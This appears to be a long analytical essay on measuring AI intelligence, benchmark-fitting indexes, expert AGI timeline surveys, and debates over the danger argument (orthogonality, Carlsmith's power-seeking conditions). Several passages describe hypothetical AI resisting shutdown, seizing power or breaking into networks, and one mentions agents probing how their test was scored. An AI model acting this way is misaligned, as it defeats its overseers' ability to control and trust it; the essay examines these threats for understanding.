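Laplace's rule estimates the chance that a coin's next flip will be heads. Its estimate starts at one-half, rises to five-sixths after four heads in a row, and is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance does slightly better if that is the coin's true bias. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a few hundred flips, and much better on coins with other biases. But if the flips alternate between heads and tails, the rule keeps predicting about 50%, while a person soon notices the pattern. A person is therefore more general than the rule, which is more general than the fixed guess.

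These three are easy to rank because each can learn nearly everything the one below it can. It might be impossible to rank two learners that notice different patterns, so the example supports a rough ranking with large steps rather than a precise scale.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, writing in The Intrinsic Perspective, recognised that the theorem ignores how likely each problem is, so he relied on a broader principle that getting better at one thing usually means getting worse at another. He thought that no organism could resist heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents and also hunt better than a pack of orcas, and that a superintelligence was impossible for the same reason. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly expect an AI that can both fold proteins and fold laundry to do each task worse than a specialist.

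One of Hoel's readers replied that such trade-offs apply only to a system that is already as good as it can be. A program that is bad at everything can improve at everything at once, and people may also be far from the limit. A superintelligence would have to beat people, not every specialised program, and it could use those programs as tools, as people use calculators. Hoel first published his essay in 2017 and later added that single AI systems had become good at many different tasks. He now expects to see human-equivalent AI in his lifetime, but still thinks superintelligence is impossible.

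### Uneven ability

Even if one machine can do many things, it may do them at very different levels. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) builds on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which far exceed people at some tasks and fall well below them at others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI will stay uneven in this way and never pass through a stage of being roughly like a person. The usual sequence from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence would then leave out the most likely kind of machine. Schneider warns that people who wait for humanlike AI as a sign that superintelligence is close could be caught off guard.

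When abilities are uneven, an overall score depends on how the scorer weights them. Suppose a machine gets 9 out of 10 for mathematics and 3 for everyday planning, while a person gets 5 and 8. With equal weights, the person wins 6.5 to 6. If mathematics counts for 60%, the machine wins 6.6 to 6.2. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any choice of weights is arbitrary, since another equally plausible choice would give a very different result.

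The exception is a machine that scored 9 for both, which would beat the person whatever the weights were. So we can say that a machine is better than people in every field without having a single scale, and this is close to what Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this will happen, because they expect people to remain better at some things as long as machines work differently from brains. That seems likely, but it leaves open how important those things will be, and Bostrom's definition requires machines to be better only in "practically every" field.

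They also argue that if intelligence is many quantities, one basic mistake or one brilliant result does not show how well a machine can do anything else. For example, an image-recognition program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has made an error no person would make. That error would show that the program was far below human level if intelligence were one quantity. If it is many, the error reveals one weakness, much as an optical illusion does in human vision.

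### The range above people

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) argued that Bostrom treated intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single value. Davis accepted that this might be only a simplification, but thought the prediction of a fast rise from human to superhuman intelligence depended on it.

Some quantities connected with intelligence, such as processing speed and memory, extend easily beyond human levels. Davis objects that nobody knows how they relate to the quality of thinking. We can't use brain size to calibrate intelligence across species because nobody has a useful measure of animal intelligence to compare it with. He wrote that speed only saves time, since a slow machine can do whatever a fast one can if people are willing to wait. This is true, but it understates the value of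 saving time, because a person may not live long enough to finish the same work.

Davis also questioned whether more intelligence always brings more power. Bostrom noted that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity made people far more powerful than other apes. Davis replied that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be to people as people are to mice. Davis asked what would happen if it were more like an elephant compared with a mouse, since elephants have much bigger brains than mice but have never been able to control them.

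MIRI objected in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom never called intelligence infinite or said it could make a machine omnipotent. That corrects Davis's account of Bostrom's book but doesn't supply the missing measure of intelligence. The elephant and chimpanzee examples together suggest that what matters is which abilities a mind gains. Unlike elephants, people gained language and the ability to build on one another's discoveries. Anyone who predicts a similar jump beyond people should therefore be able to name the new abilities that would cause it, and a position on a scale doesn't identify them.

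### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The philosophical objections concern all possible minds. For AI models there is also data, which the Epoch Capabilities Index puts on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. It gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

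This is an S-shaped logistic curve. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Much weaker models score close to 0% and much stronger ones close to 100%. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in ability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all.

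In this invented example, the old and new models have no test in common. Both slopes are 1 and the difficulty of test A is set at 0:

| Model | Score on test A | Score on test B | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | Not taken | 73% | 4 |

The old model scored 50% on test A, so its ability equals that test's difficulty, which is 0. On the curve, the middle model's 88% on test A puts its ability 2 points higher, at 2. Its 27% on test B puts it 1 point below that test's difficulty, which must therefore be 3. The new model's 73% on test B puts it 1 point above that difficulty, at 4. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 5% for the old model on test B and about 98% for the new model on test A.

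Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They then found the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched all the scores at once.

Nothing in the scores determines where the scale's zero should be or how large a unit is. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. So does doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore chose one benchmark, WinoGrande, and fixed its difficulty at 0 and its slope at 1. (The published index uses a different zero and unit to make the numbers easier to read.)

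On their scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Ratios between these scores are meaningless, as they are for temperatures in Celsius, because the zero point is arbitrary. GPT-5's score is about 1.7 times GPT-4's, but if the zero were one point higher, it would be 2.75 times GPT-4's and the predictions would be exactly as good. Gaps between scores can still be compared, so it is meaningful to say that o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between the two.

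The scale becomes unreliable above the hardest benchmarks. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 98% places a model 3.9 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 99.9% places it 6.9 points above. Fewer than 2% of the questions would then account for a gap nearly three times as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If a model answered every question correctly, its best-fitting ability would be infinite. The fitting procedure would still produce a finite number because it penalises extreme values, but that number would depend largely on the penalty.

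### What the single score leaves out

Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully describe a model, and say they used one for simplicity. The approach works fairly well, and on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions account for 81% of the variation on average.

Some of the prediction errors form a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on programming and Google DeepMind more on images. A company that chooses a model by its overall score could therefore pick the wrong one for its work.

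### How much one factor explains

The index assumes a single scale. Researchers can check how well that assumption holds using factor analysis, the method psychologists use to extract g from human test scores. They treat each model like a person taking a set of tests and calculate how much of the variation in scores one underlying factor could account for.

Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found that one factor explained 66% of the variation in language models' test scores, compared with 40% to 50% in typical human samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), whose analysis follows earlier work by Burnell and colleagues, put the share at 75%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the share was 90% on five well-known benchmarks and then looked at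 whether it had changed over time.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
| Krakauer, September 2024 onwards | 4 | 4 | 64% |

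Models are evidently much less varied than Kelly's animals. If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.875, a very high correlation, one component explains 90% of the variation. The remaining variation in Krakauer's data mostly separated school arithmetic and short programming tasks from competition mathematics and hard science questions.

The drop to 64% may mean that models have started to specialise since companies began training them to reason step by step, or it may mean nothing, because the sample is only four models. Four models can differ from one another in at most three independent ways, so one component has to explain at least a third of the variation. Replacing a single model could also change the result a lot. Krakauer calls the evidence for a second factor suggestive and says that four models are too few to confirm it.

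### What a common factor would mean

As with g in people, a strong common factor does not show that one general ability causes the scores. Time alone could produce much of the correlation between them. In a group of children aged five to fifteen, the taller ones know more words because they tend to be older, but among ten-year-olds the link would mostly disappear. Similarly, recent models are better than early ones at nearly everything, so their scores would correlate even if the skills were unrelated. Krakauer acknowledges this problem and reduces it by analysing separate periods. One factor still explained most of the variation within each period, but the periods contain very few models.

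Similar training could also produce a common factor. Companies train their models on much the same internet text and try to do well on the same well-known benchmarks. A company with more money can improve its model's mathematics, programming and general knowledge at the same time by paying for each separately.

The choice of tests also matters. Ilić and Gignac thought their benchmarks were more similar to one another than the tests given to people, which may have inflated the 66%. They declined to call their factor "artificial general intelligence" because they would expect real AGI to appear in spatial tests as well as verbal ones. According to Krakauer, they preferred to call it achievement, meaning knowledge and skills a model has already acquired.

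Factor analysis works only from differences between models, so it also can't detect a weakness that every model shares. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues found that neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 can store long-term memories. If all models had this weakness, factor analysis would miss it.

For the same reason, a strong common factor is compatible with the uneven ability that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe. Suppose three models score 90%, 95% and 99% on a mathematics test where people average 50%, and 10%, 20% and 30% on a clock-reading test where people average 95%. The two sets of scores correlate almost perfectly, so one factor explains nearly all the variation between the models. But all three models are far above people at mathematics and far below them at reading clocks. The factor ranks the models correctly, but it can't be used to determine whether any of them has reached human level.

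A common factor is still useful in practice, because it makes a model's results on some tests a good guide to its results on similar tests. It also counts against the strongest version of Kelly's view, in which each kind of thinking improves separately. Developers have so far tended to get broad improvement, even if they had to work on one skill at a time.

To make the scale more concrete, Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with METR's time horizons. The two matched closely, and each extra point of ability corresponded to tasks about 40 times as long. An ability score can therefore be translated into hours of skilled human work. But this translation has no clear meaning for tasks that no person could complete in any amount of time, and those are the tasks that would distinguish a superintelligence from a very fast human expert.

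## What each argument needs from the notion of intelligence

Neither argument needs a single scale of intelligence, but each is weaker without one. The hardware argument can use skill at AI research instead, but its proponents must then show that other abilities would grow along with that skill. The danger argument requires a machine that plans, understands how people could stop it, and outperforms them at a few things that bring power. Two philosophers have argued that no single meaning of "intelligence" makes all the premises of the danger argument true. Their objection is strong against the claim that a superintelligence could have any goal at all, but much weaker against the claim that one might have a dangerous goal.

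### The least that "intelligence" has to mean

We can see how much each argument depends on the word "intelligence" by replacing it in each premise with the weakest definition that keeps the premise plausible.

| Premise | Least demanding meaning |
|---|---|
| A machine that matches the brain has human-level intelligence | Ability to do the cognitive work that people do |
| Far more intelligent machines soon follow | Skill at AI research for the feedback, and ability in practically every field for the result to be a superintelligence |
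| People build a machine much more intelligent than themselves | Outdoing people at tasks that bring power |
| Intelligence can go with almost any final goal | Skill at reaching goals |
| The machine seeks resources and continued existence | Ability to plan, using a realistic picture of the world |
| The machine wins a conflict with people | Outdoing people at tasks that bring power, even when they resist |

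None of these meanings requires intelligence to be a single number. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a house's quality also has many dimensions, but a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack.

However, the meanings of "intelligence" differ, and an argument fails if its premises could be about different machines. The hardware argument has to show that skill at AI research leads to ability in practically every field. The danger argument has to show that a machine able to defeat people could still have a goal that no sensible person would choose.

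### From research skill to other abilities

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers also restated the explosion argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is one thing. This version replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H, where H is something people care about. It assumes that people can build systems with more G than they have themselves, and that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G. It also assumes that a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. If these assumptions hold, G explodes and H grows with it, unless something like a war or a ban prevents this. Chalmers suggested programming ability for G and some kind of reasoning for H.

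The process doesn't have to continue forever. If each generation has 10% more G than the one that built it, G reaches a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. If a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, H reaches a hundred times its starting level after 73 generations.

Chalmers called it a substantive open question whether the capacities people care about would increase with G. He thought scientific ability was more likely to do so than happiness. But the argument only requires that the ability to *create* systems with such a capacity increase with G. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, built a system that beat Kasparov, though they could not have beaten him themselves. Chalmers suspected that enough capacities would increase with G to make an intelligence explosion interesting. The strong common factor in AI models' test scores gives this view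 some support, though it may partly reflect developers' decisions to work on many skills at once.

Naming a specific skill also helps with measurement. Chalmers noted that if the explosion argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure. Research output per hour at least has a unit that matters to the feedback loop. But naming a skill does not answer Thorstad's objection, since returns to research skill can diminish as easily as returns to intelligence.

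### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the danger argument to two premises. According to the singularity claim, superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. According to the orthogonality thesis, any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Together these are supposed to show that superintelligent AI is an existential risk, one that could end in human extinction. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on a charitable reading, but that the two readings don't fit together:

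1. The singularity claim is about *general* intelligence, since its defenders describe superintelligence as human intelligence with more of everything.
2. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. Bostrom defined the word this way when he stated the thesis.
3. An argument is valid only if its terms keep the same meaning throughout, so the two premises do not combine.
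4. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine that greatly exceeds people should be able to do so too.
5. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the singularity claim becomes doubtful, because a purely instrumental system stays inside its task.

The last step needs the most explanation. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, but it isn't dangerous because it processes only the board position. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as its power supply. Müller and Cannon call this moving between "frames" and regard it as a mark of general intelligence. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

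Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary improved version of AlphaGo. Believers in the danger argument expect it to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

They consider two ways to rescue the argument. The first is that no goal is really better than any other, so a superintelligence would have nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. Defenders of the danger argument would then have to state and justify this relativism. The second is that the machine might see that its goal is wrong but not be moved to change it. That is possible, but the argument would then depend on a claim about motivation and would no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

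Müller and Cannon accept that very capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly, and they admit that they may have missed a sound version of the argument.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replied that all intelligence is instrumental, so both premises can use "intelligence" in the same sense. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and thinks it sometimes would. But, following Bostrom, he expects a paperclip maximiser to judge alternative goals by its existing one, which it would nearly always keep.

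His exception is a threat combined with a bribe. A stronger machine orders the paperclip maximiser to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. It will destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find if the maximiser refuses, and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser obeys. The maximiser gives up its goal because this produces more paperclips. It has considered the whole situation, including its own goals, using only instrumental reasoning.

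Häggström also distinguishes two senses in which AlphaGo+++ might lack access to a thought, since it might be unable to consider the thought or unable to reach it as a conclusion. It can certainly consider whether killing everyone would be bad, since people can. Whether it would conclude that it was bad depends on what "bad" means. If the machine takes the word to mean "leading to fewer wins at Go", it would not reach that conclusion. Greater intelligence makes false conclusions harder to reach, so a machine's failure to accept a moral claim need not be a failure of intelligence.

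This reply works only if no moral truth would motivate the machine regardless of its goal. Häggström says such a truth would have to exist, be discoverable by any sufficiently intelligent agent, and lead any such agent that discovers it to act on it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it holds but admits that if it did, most of his reasoning would fail, because he assumes that a machine can have a stable goal of making paperclips.

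Even then, people might not be safe. Häggström recalls Bostrom's scenario in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on this might replace human beings with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström treats the Tall Order as a reason to lower the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the risk would be 10% if the Tall Order were false and zero if it were true. Someone who gives it a 20% chance of being true should then put the risk at 8%.

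### Where they disagree

Müller and Cannon's charge of invalidity is the weaker part of their case, because a machine can have general abilities without being flexible about its goals. Legg and Hutter's definition, which Müller and Cannon cite as an example of instrumental intelligence, already requires success "in a wide range of environments". A machine could meet that definition and understand power supplies, banks and people even if its only goal is to win at Go.

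Defining intelligence as success at tasks makes the orthogonality thesis easier to accept but less informative. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) notes that such a definition implicitly treats intelligence as separable from goals. We cannot infer from this definition whether the machines developers build will keep bad goals after thinking about them.

The disagreement is therefore about how reflection affects a mind's goals. Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes revise their goals on ethical grounds, which is a good reason to doubt that *every* intelligent machine would keep its original goal. But reflection would remove the danger only if it changed bad goals reliably, early enough and in people's favour, and human history offers little assurance that it would.

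Häggström's reply is most convincing for a machine with one fixed final goal, because the machine could use that goal to judge alternatives. He leaves open whether people have final goals, and suggests that confusion about what they want is one reason their goals change. A language model trained on human writing may resemble people in this respect. If so, its goals could change through reflection or outside influence, for better or worse.

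Häggström also reports a position between these two, from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, who suggests that reflection might lead machines with many different starting goals to a limited number of stable ones. Developers would then have less freedom to choose a machine's goals than the orthogonality thesis implies, and would need to give it starting goals that lead to a good result.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people worried about AI defend the modest claim that such a machine is possible but then rely on a stronger one, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. This criticism would apply even if Häggström were right about everything.

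### Carlsmith's three conditions

Carlsmith, whose estimates of the brain's computing power appeared earlier, restated the danger argument in 2021 without relying on superintelligence or AGI. He asks whether an AI system has three properties:

- **Advanced capability:** it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
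- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because it models only the game of Go. Writing an excellent business plan does not by itself make a language model a planner, since the model may not have chosen its words to achieve any objective of its own. A strategically aware planner could predict the results of resisting shutdown roughly as accurately as a person could, and would use that prediction in its plans.

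Carlsmith's version benefits greatly from being specific. Many systems working together can meet its conditions without having a simple goal or maximising anything, and people can test for each property separately. Müller and Cannon could still ask why a machine aware of so much would not reflect on its goals. But Carlsmith argues that it may be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy, and this does not require that any goal is possible. The dispute is then about the machines developers are likely to build rather than all possible minds, and experiments can help to resolve it.

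In exchange, he gives up the suggestion that danger follows almost automatically from intelligence. He argues in six steps, from the feasibility of such systems to the permanent loss of human power, and any of the steps can fail. He also thinks planning systems might be a minor part of the economy, because tasks such as translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require them. In 2021, he put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

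Carlsmith's conditions do not mark a clear point where danger begins either. Some systems that meet them would not be very threatening, and the tasks that bring power change as society and technology change. He writes that he has never found a good capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for the risk, and he doubts that one exists.

### Defining AI by its effects or by a job

The definition of transformative AI does not use the word "intelligence". In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Thousands of narrow programs could bring about such a change together, and economists could look for it in output and growth figures without deciding whether any program could think.

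The definition is weak because it does not specify what a machine must be able to do. Carlsmith objects that a transformation of that size is "the result, not the cause", so the definition cannot help explain why AI would produce one. The transformation's timing would also depend on how quickly companies adopted AI and whether governments allowed it. AI could also, in principle, take power from people without first producing any particular rate of economic growth.

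An automated AI researcher, which OpenAI has set a target date for building, fits the feedback step much better. It is close to Chalmers's capacity G, and a company can check for it by looking at finished research. But we could infer nothing from it about the system's goals, and little about its ability outside research. Even if AI research were fully automated, we could not conclude that progress would keep accelerating.

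### A brilliant researcher that is bad with people

A system that is superb at AI research but poor at dealing with people would not be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, which includes social skills. Susan Schneider would call it a savant system.

The feedback step could still work, because improving a learning algorithm requires little social skill, and people could handle the meetings and buy the chips. As with any other system, the loop would need strong enough returns and enough computing power for experiments. To reach superintelligence, the system would also have to design a successor with the social skills it lacked. It might be able to do this using records of human conversation, but if the successor had to learn by working with people, the pace of those interactions would limit its progress.

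Chalmers observes that machines smarter than people could decide that creating successors was not in their interests. The danger argument's reasoning also suggests this, since a machine that protects its goal should hesitate to build a stronger one that might not share that goal.

The danger argument depends heavily on what "bad with people" means. If the system is merely unpersuasive, it can still meet Carlsmith's conditions, because it could gain power through research or hacking. If it cannot predict what people will do, it lacks much of the strategic awareness it would need to evade them. Any attempt to seize power would then probably be clumsy, and easier for people to notice and stop. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power.

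### A system that wins every test but cannot finish a project

Suppose a system beats people at every test but cannot carry out a long project alone. It loses track of the purpose, repeats mistakes or fails to notice that a plan has stopped working. Judged by its test results, it looks closer to superintelligence than the unsociable researcher does. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, yet cannot respond flexibly to everything people can.

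Such a system would speed up AI research without starting the feedback loop. If guiding long projects takes a tenth of researchers' time, a system that did everything else instantly would make them ten times as productive, and further improvement at short tasks would add nothing. The loop could start only if the system also helped to lengthen the projects that AI could manage. Developers might avoid part of the problem by splitting a project into short pieces and having several systems check one another's work, although something would still have to guide the whole project.

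The danger argument is weaker for this system too, because taking and holding power over people who resist is a long project. But Carlsmith does not require a planner to have long-term objectives or to keep planning between tasks. A system could break into a computer network during a single task because that helped with the task. The OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident seem to have had little aim beyond learning how their test was scored. Such harm would be easier to contain than a lasting bid for power, unless many such systems could pass plans to one another and continue where the last one stopped.

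## Dates from expert surveys, panels and prediction platforms

Researchers' and forecasters' median estimates of when AI will match or surpass people range from 2028 to 2116. Some of that spread is real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but much of it arises because the questions describe different events, or nearly the same event in different words. Most of these researchers and forecasters have also underestimated recent progress on benchmarks, in some cases by years. That is a reason to distrust the later dates, though a weaker one than it seems, because nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI itself.

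### How AI Impacts gets a date from a survey

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues, most recently in 2024. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and judge what machines could do regardless of whether anyone would adopt them.

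AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked about HLMI in two ways. Some respondents said how many years it would take for HLMI to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely, while others gave its probability within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Both questions ask for points on the same curve, so the answers should match, but people who estimate probabilities have tended to give later dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), puts the effect of such framing at ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

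Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. As Adamczewski (2024) describes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves into one. AI Impacts has usually averaged the curves, and its median is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

A typical respondent might not accept that year. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 95%, 45% and 20%. The average is about 53%, so the combined forecast passes 50% before 2040, although two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer.

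The choice of curve matters most for late dates. If someone gives a 35% chance within 50 years, the longest period in the question, the year their probability reaches 50% is later than any date they were asked about, so it has to be estimated from the analyst's curve.

### Two medians 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047. The median for full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, was 2116.

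These dates are in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, including deciding which task to do next, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation could come before HLMI, because there are tasks that nobody does for a living, but it could not come after. A consistent respondent should therefore think full automation at least as likely as HLMI by any given year, and give it the same median date or an earlier one.

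AI Impacts gave each participant a random selection of the questions, so the two medians need not come from the same people, and nobody had to contradict themselves to produce the gap. Because the selection was random, the groups should have held similar opinions about AI on average. The survey was in effect an experiment on wording, and changing "every task" to "every occupation" moved the median date by 69 years.

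The gap is much smaller at the early end. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, ten years apart. The 2116 date depends heavily on the far ends of the analysts' curves, which probably exaggerates the gap but doesn't explain it.

Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation takes longer because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey asked when machines could replace workers, not when they will have done so, so this explanation works only if respondents pictured actual replacement, as some may have. Respondents may also have taken "every task" to mean the kind of task researchers test, while "every occupation" made them think of nurses, plumbers and whichever job would be automated last.

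The surveys can't show which median is closer to what researchers believe. Adamczewski's reanalysis also combines the task and occupation questions, which gives a date between the two medians of 2047 and 2116. Quoting this date is more honest than quoting only one median, but the date averages two answers that can't both be right.

### The newest edition

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results of the fourth survey. The median forecast is now 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The gap has shrunk to 56 years, but AI Impacts still finds its size hard to explain.

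AI Impacts published this edition, the newest, in September 2026, but it reports what researchers thought nearly two years ago. They answered in December 2024, before GPT-5 and before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic.

It is also unclear how well the respondents represent the field. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and removing people invited by mistake left the 1,580 in the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. In the 2023 survey, most groups had replied at similar rates, which is some reassurance. But staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues surveyed. Sarma and colleagues worry instead that people who choose to work on AI may be too optimistic about it. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys,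 argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people have underrated the method because they misunderstand it.

An older survey gave a similar date for a much easier milestone. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found a median of 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", and 2075 for a 90% chance. It used the same term as AI Impacts but defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A machine could meet this definition even if it were worse than people at many jobs and more expensive at all of them.

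### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which questions the same people repeatedly over three years. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel includes leading AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

The institute's June 2026 update, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defined AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including accounting, law and engineering. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

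A conditional median leaves out the possibility that the event never happens, or happens too late to count. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, and half of that chance falls before 2050, then the chance of AGI by 2050 is:

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The plain median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%, so it must be later than 2050. It would be about 2062 if the experts spread the rest of the probability evenly from 2050 to 2100. (This is approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are each medians across the panel and may come from different people.) The panel's 2050 is therefore a different kind of number from AI Impacts' 2042.

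The event being forecast is also the panel's agreement rather than AGI itself. This is a sensible way to resolve a question that no single test can settle, but experts may take years to agree, and their standards may rise as machines improve. Such forecasts are easy to misreport. A forecaster who expects 30% of a panel to choose an outcome doesn't necessarily give that outcome a 30% chance, since they could be certain that exactly 30% will choose it and that the majority won't. The institute revised its first report on the panel after readers found an error involving this type of question.

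The experts' date for the institute's AGI was later than the one for AI Impacts' HLMI, even though AGI as the institute defines it should come sooner, because it leaves out physical work and doesn't have to be cheap. The experts were also answering after another sixteen months of rapid progress.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anybody can make forecasts. For a question about a date, each forecaster enters a probability curve over the possible dates. The site combines the curves, giving recent ones more weight, and shows the median. Its scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score if they enter what they really believe, so somebody who thinks an event has a 70% chance should expect a lower score from entering 90%.

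The site has two main questions about AGI. The one on "weakly general AI" requires a single system to do four things:

- converse well enough to win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a defunct contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on puzzles that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- beat three-quarters of test-takers on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test;
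- explore every room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game from the 1980s, after less than 100 hours of play.

The question on the "first general AI system" sets a harder test. The system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who send it text, images and audio and try to expose it. It must average 90% on exam questions from a wide range of subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. It must also assemble a detailed model car when given a suitable robot body and written instructions.

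On Metaculus's question list of 26 July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for the weak version, from about 1,800 people, and October 2032 for the other, from about 1,900.

Anyone can check whether a system has met these criteria, but they differ from what people usually mean by AGI. Models that reach gold-medal standard on olympiad problems will have little trouble with the SAT, so the weak question probably depends on the chatbot contest, the video game, and whether somebody runs the tests. A robot could pass every part of the harder question and still be a poor lawyer, and a machine that beat every lawyer would fail the question if it couldn't build the car.

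Sarma and colleagues think this narrowing makes dates on such platforms earlier than those from surveys. They also note that Metaculus has a good record on questions that have resolved. When its forecasters give events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Most of those questions were short-term, though, and forecasts of AGI in the 2030s can't be scored for years. Some other platforms use real money, and a bet on a distant event ties up the stake until the question resolves. Few people are willing to bet on those terms, so a rich participant can move the price.

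### The dates side by side

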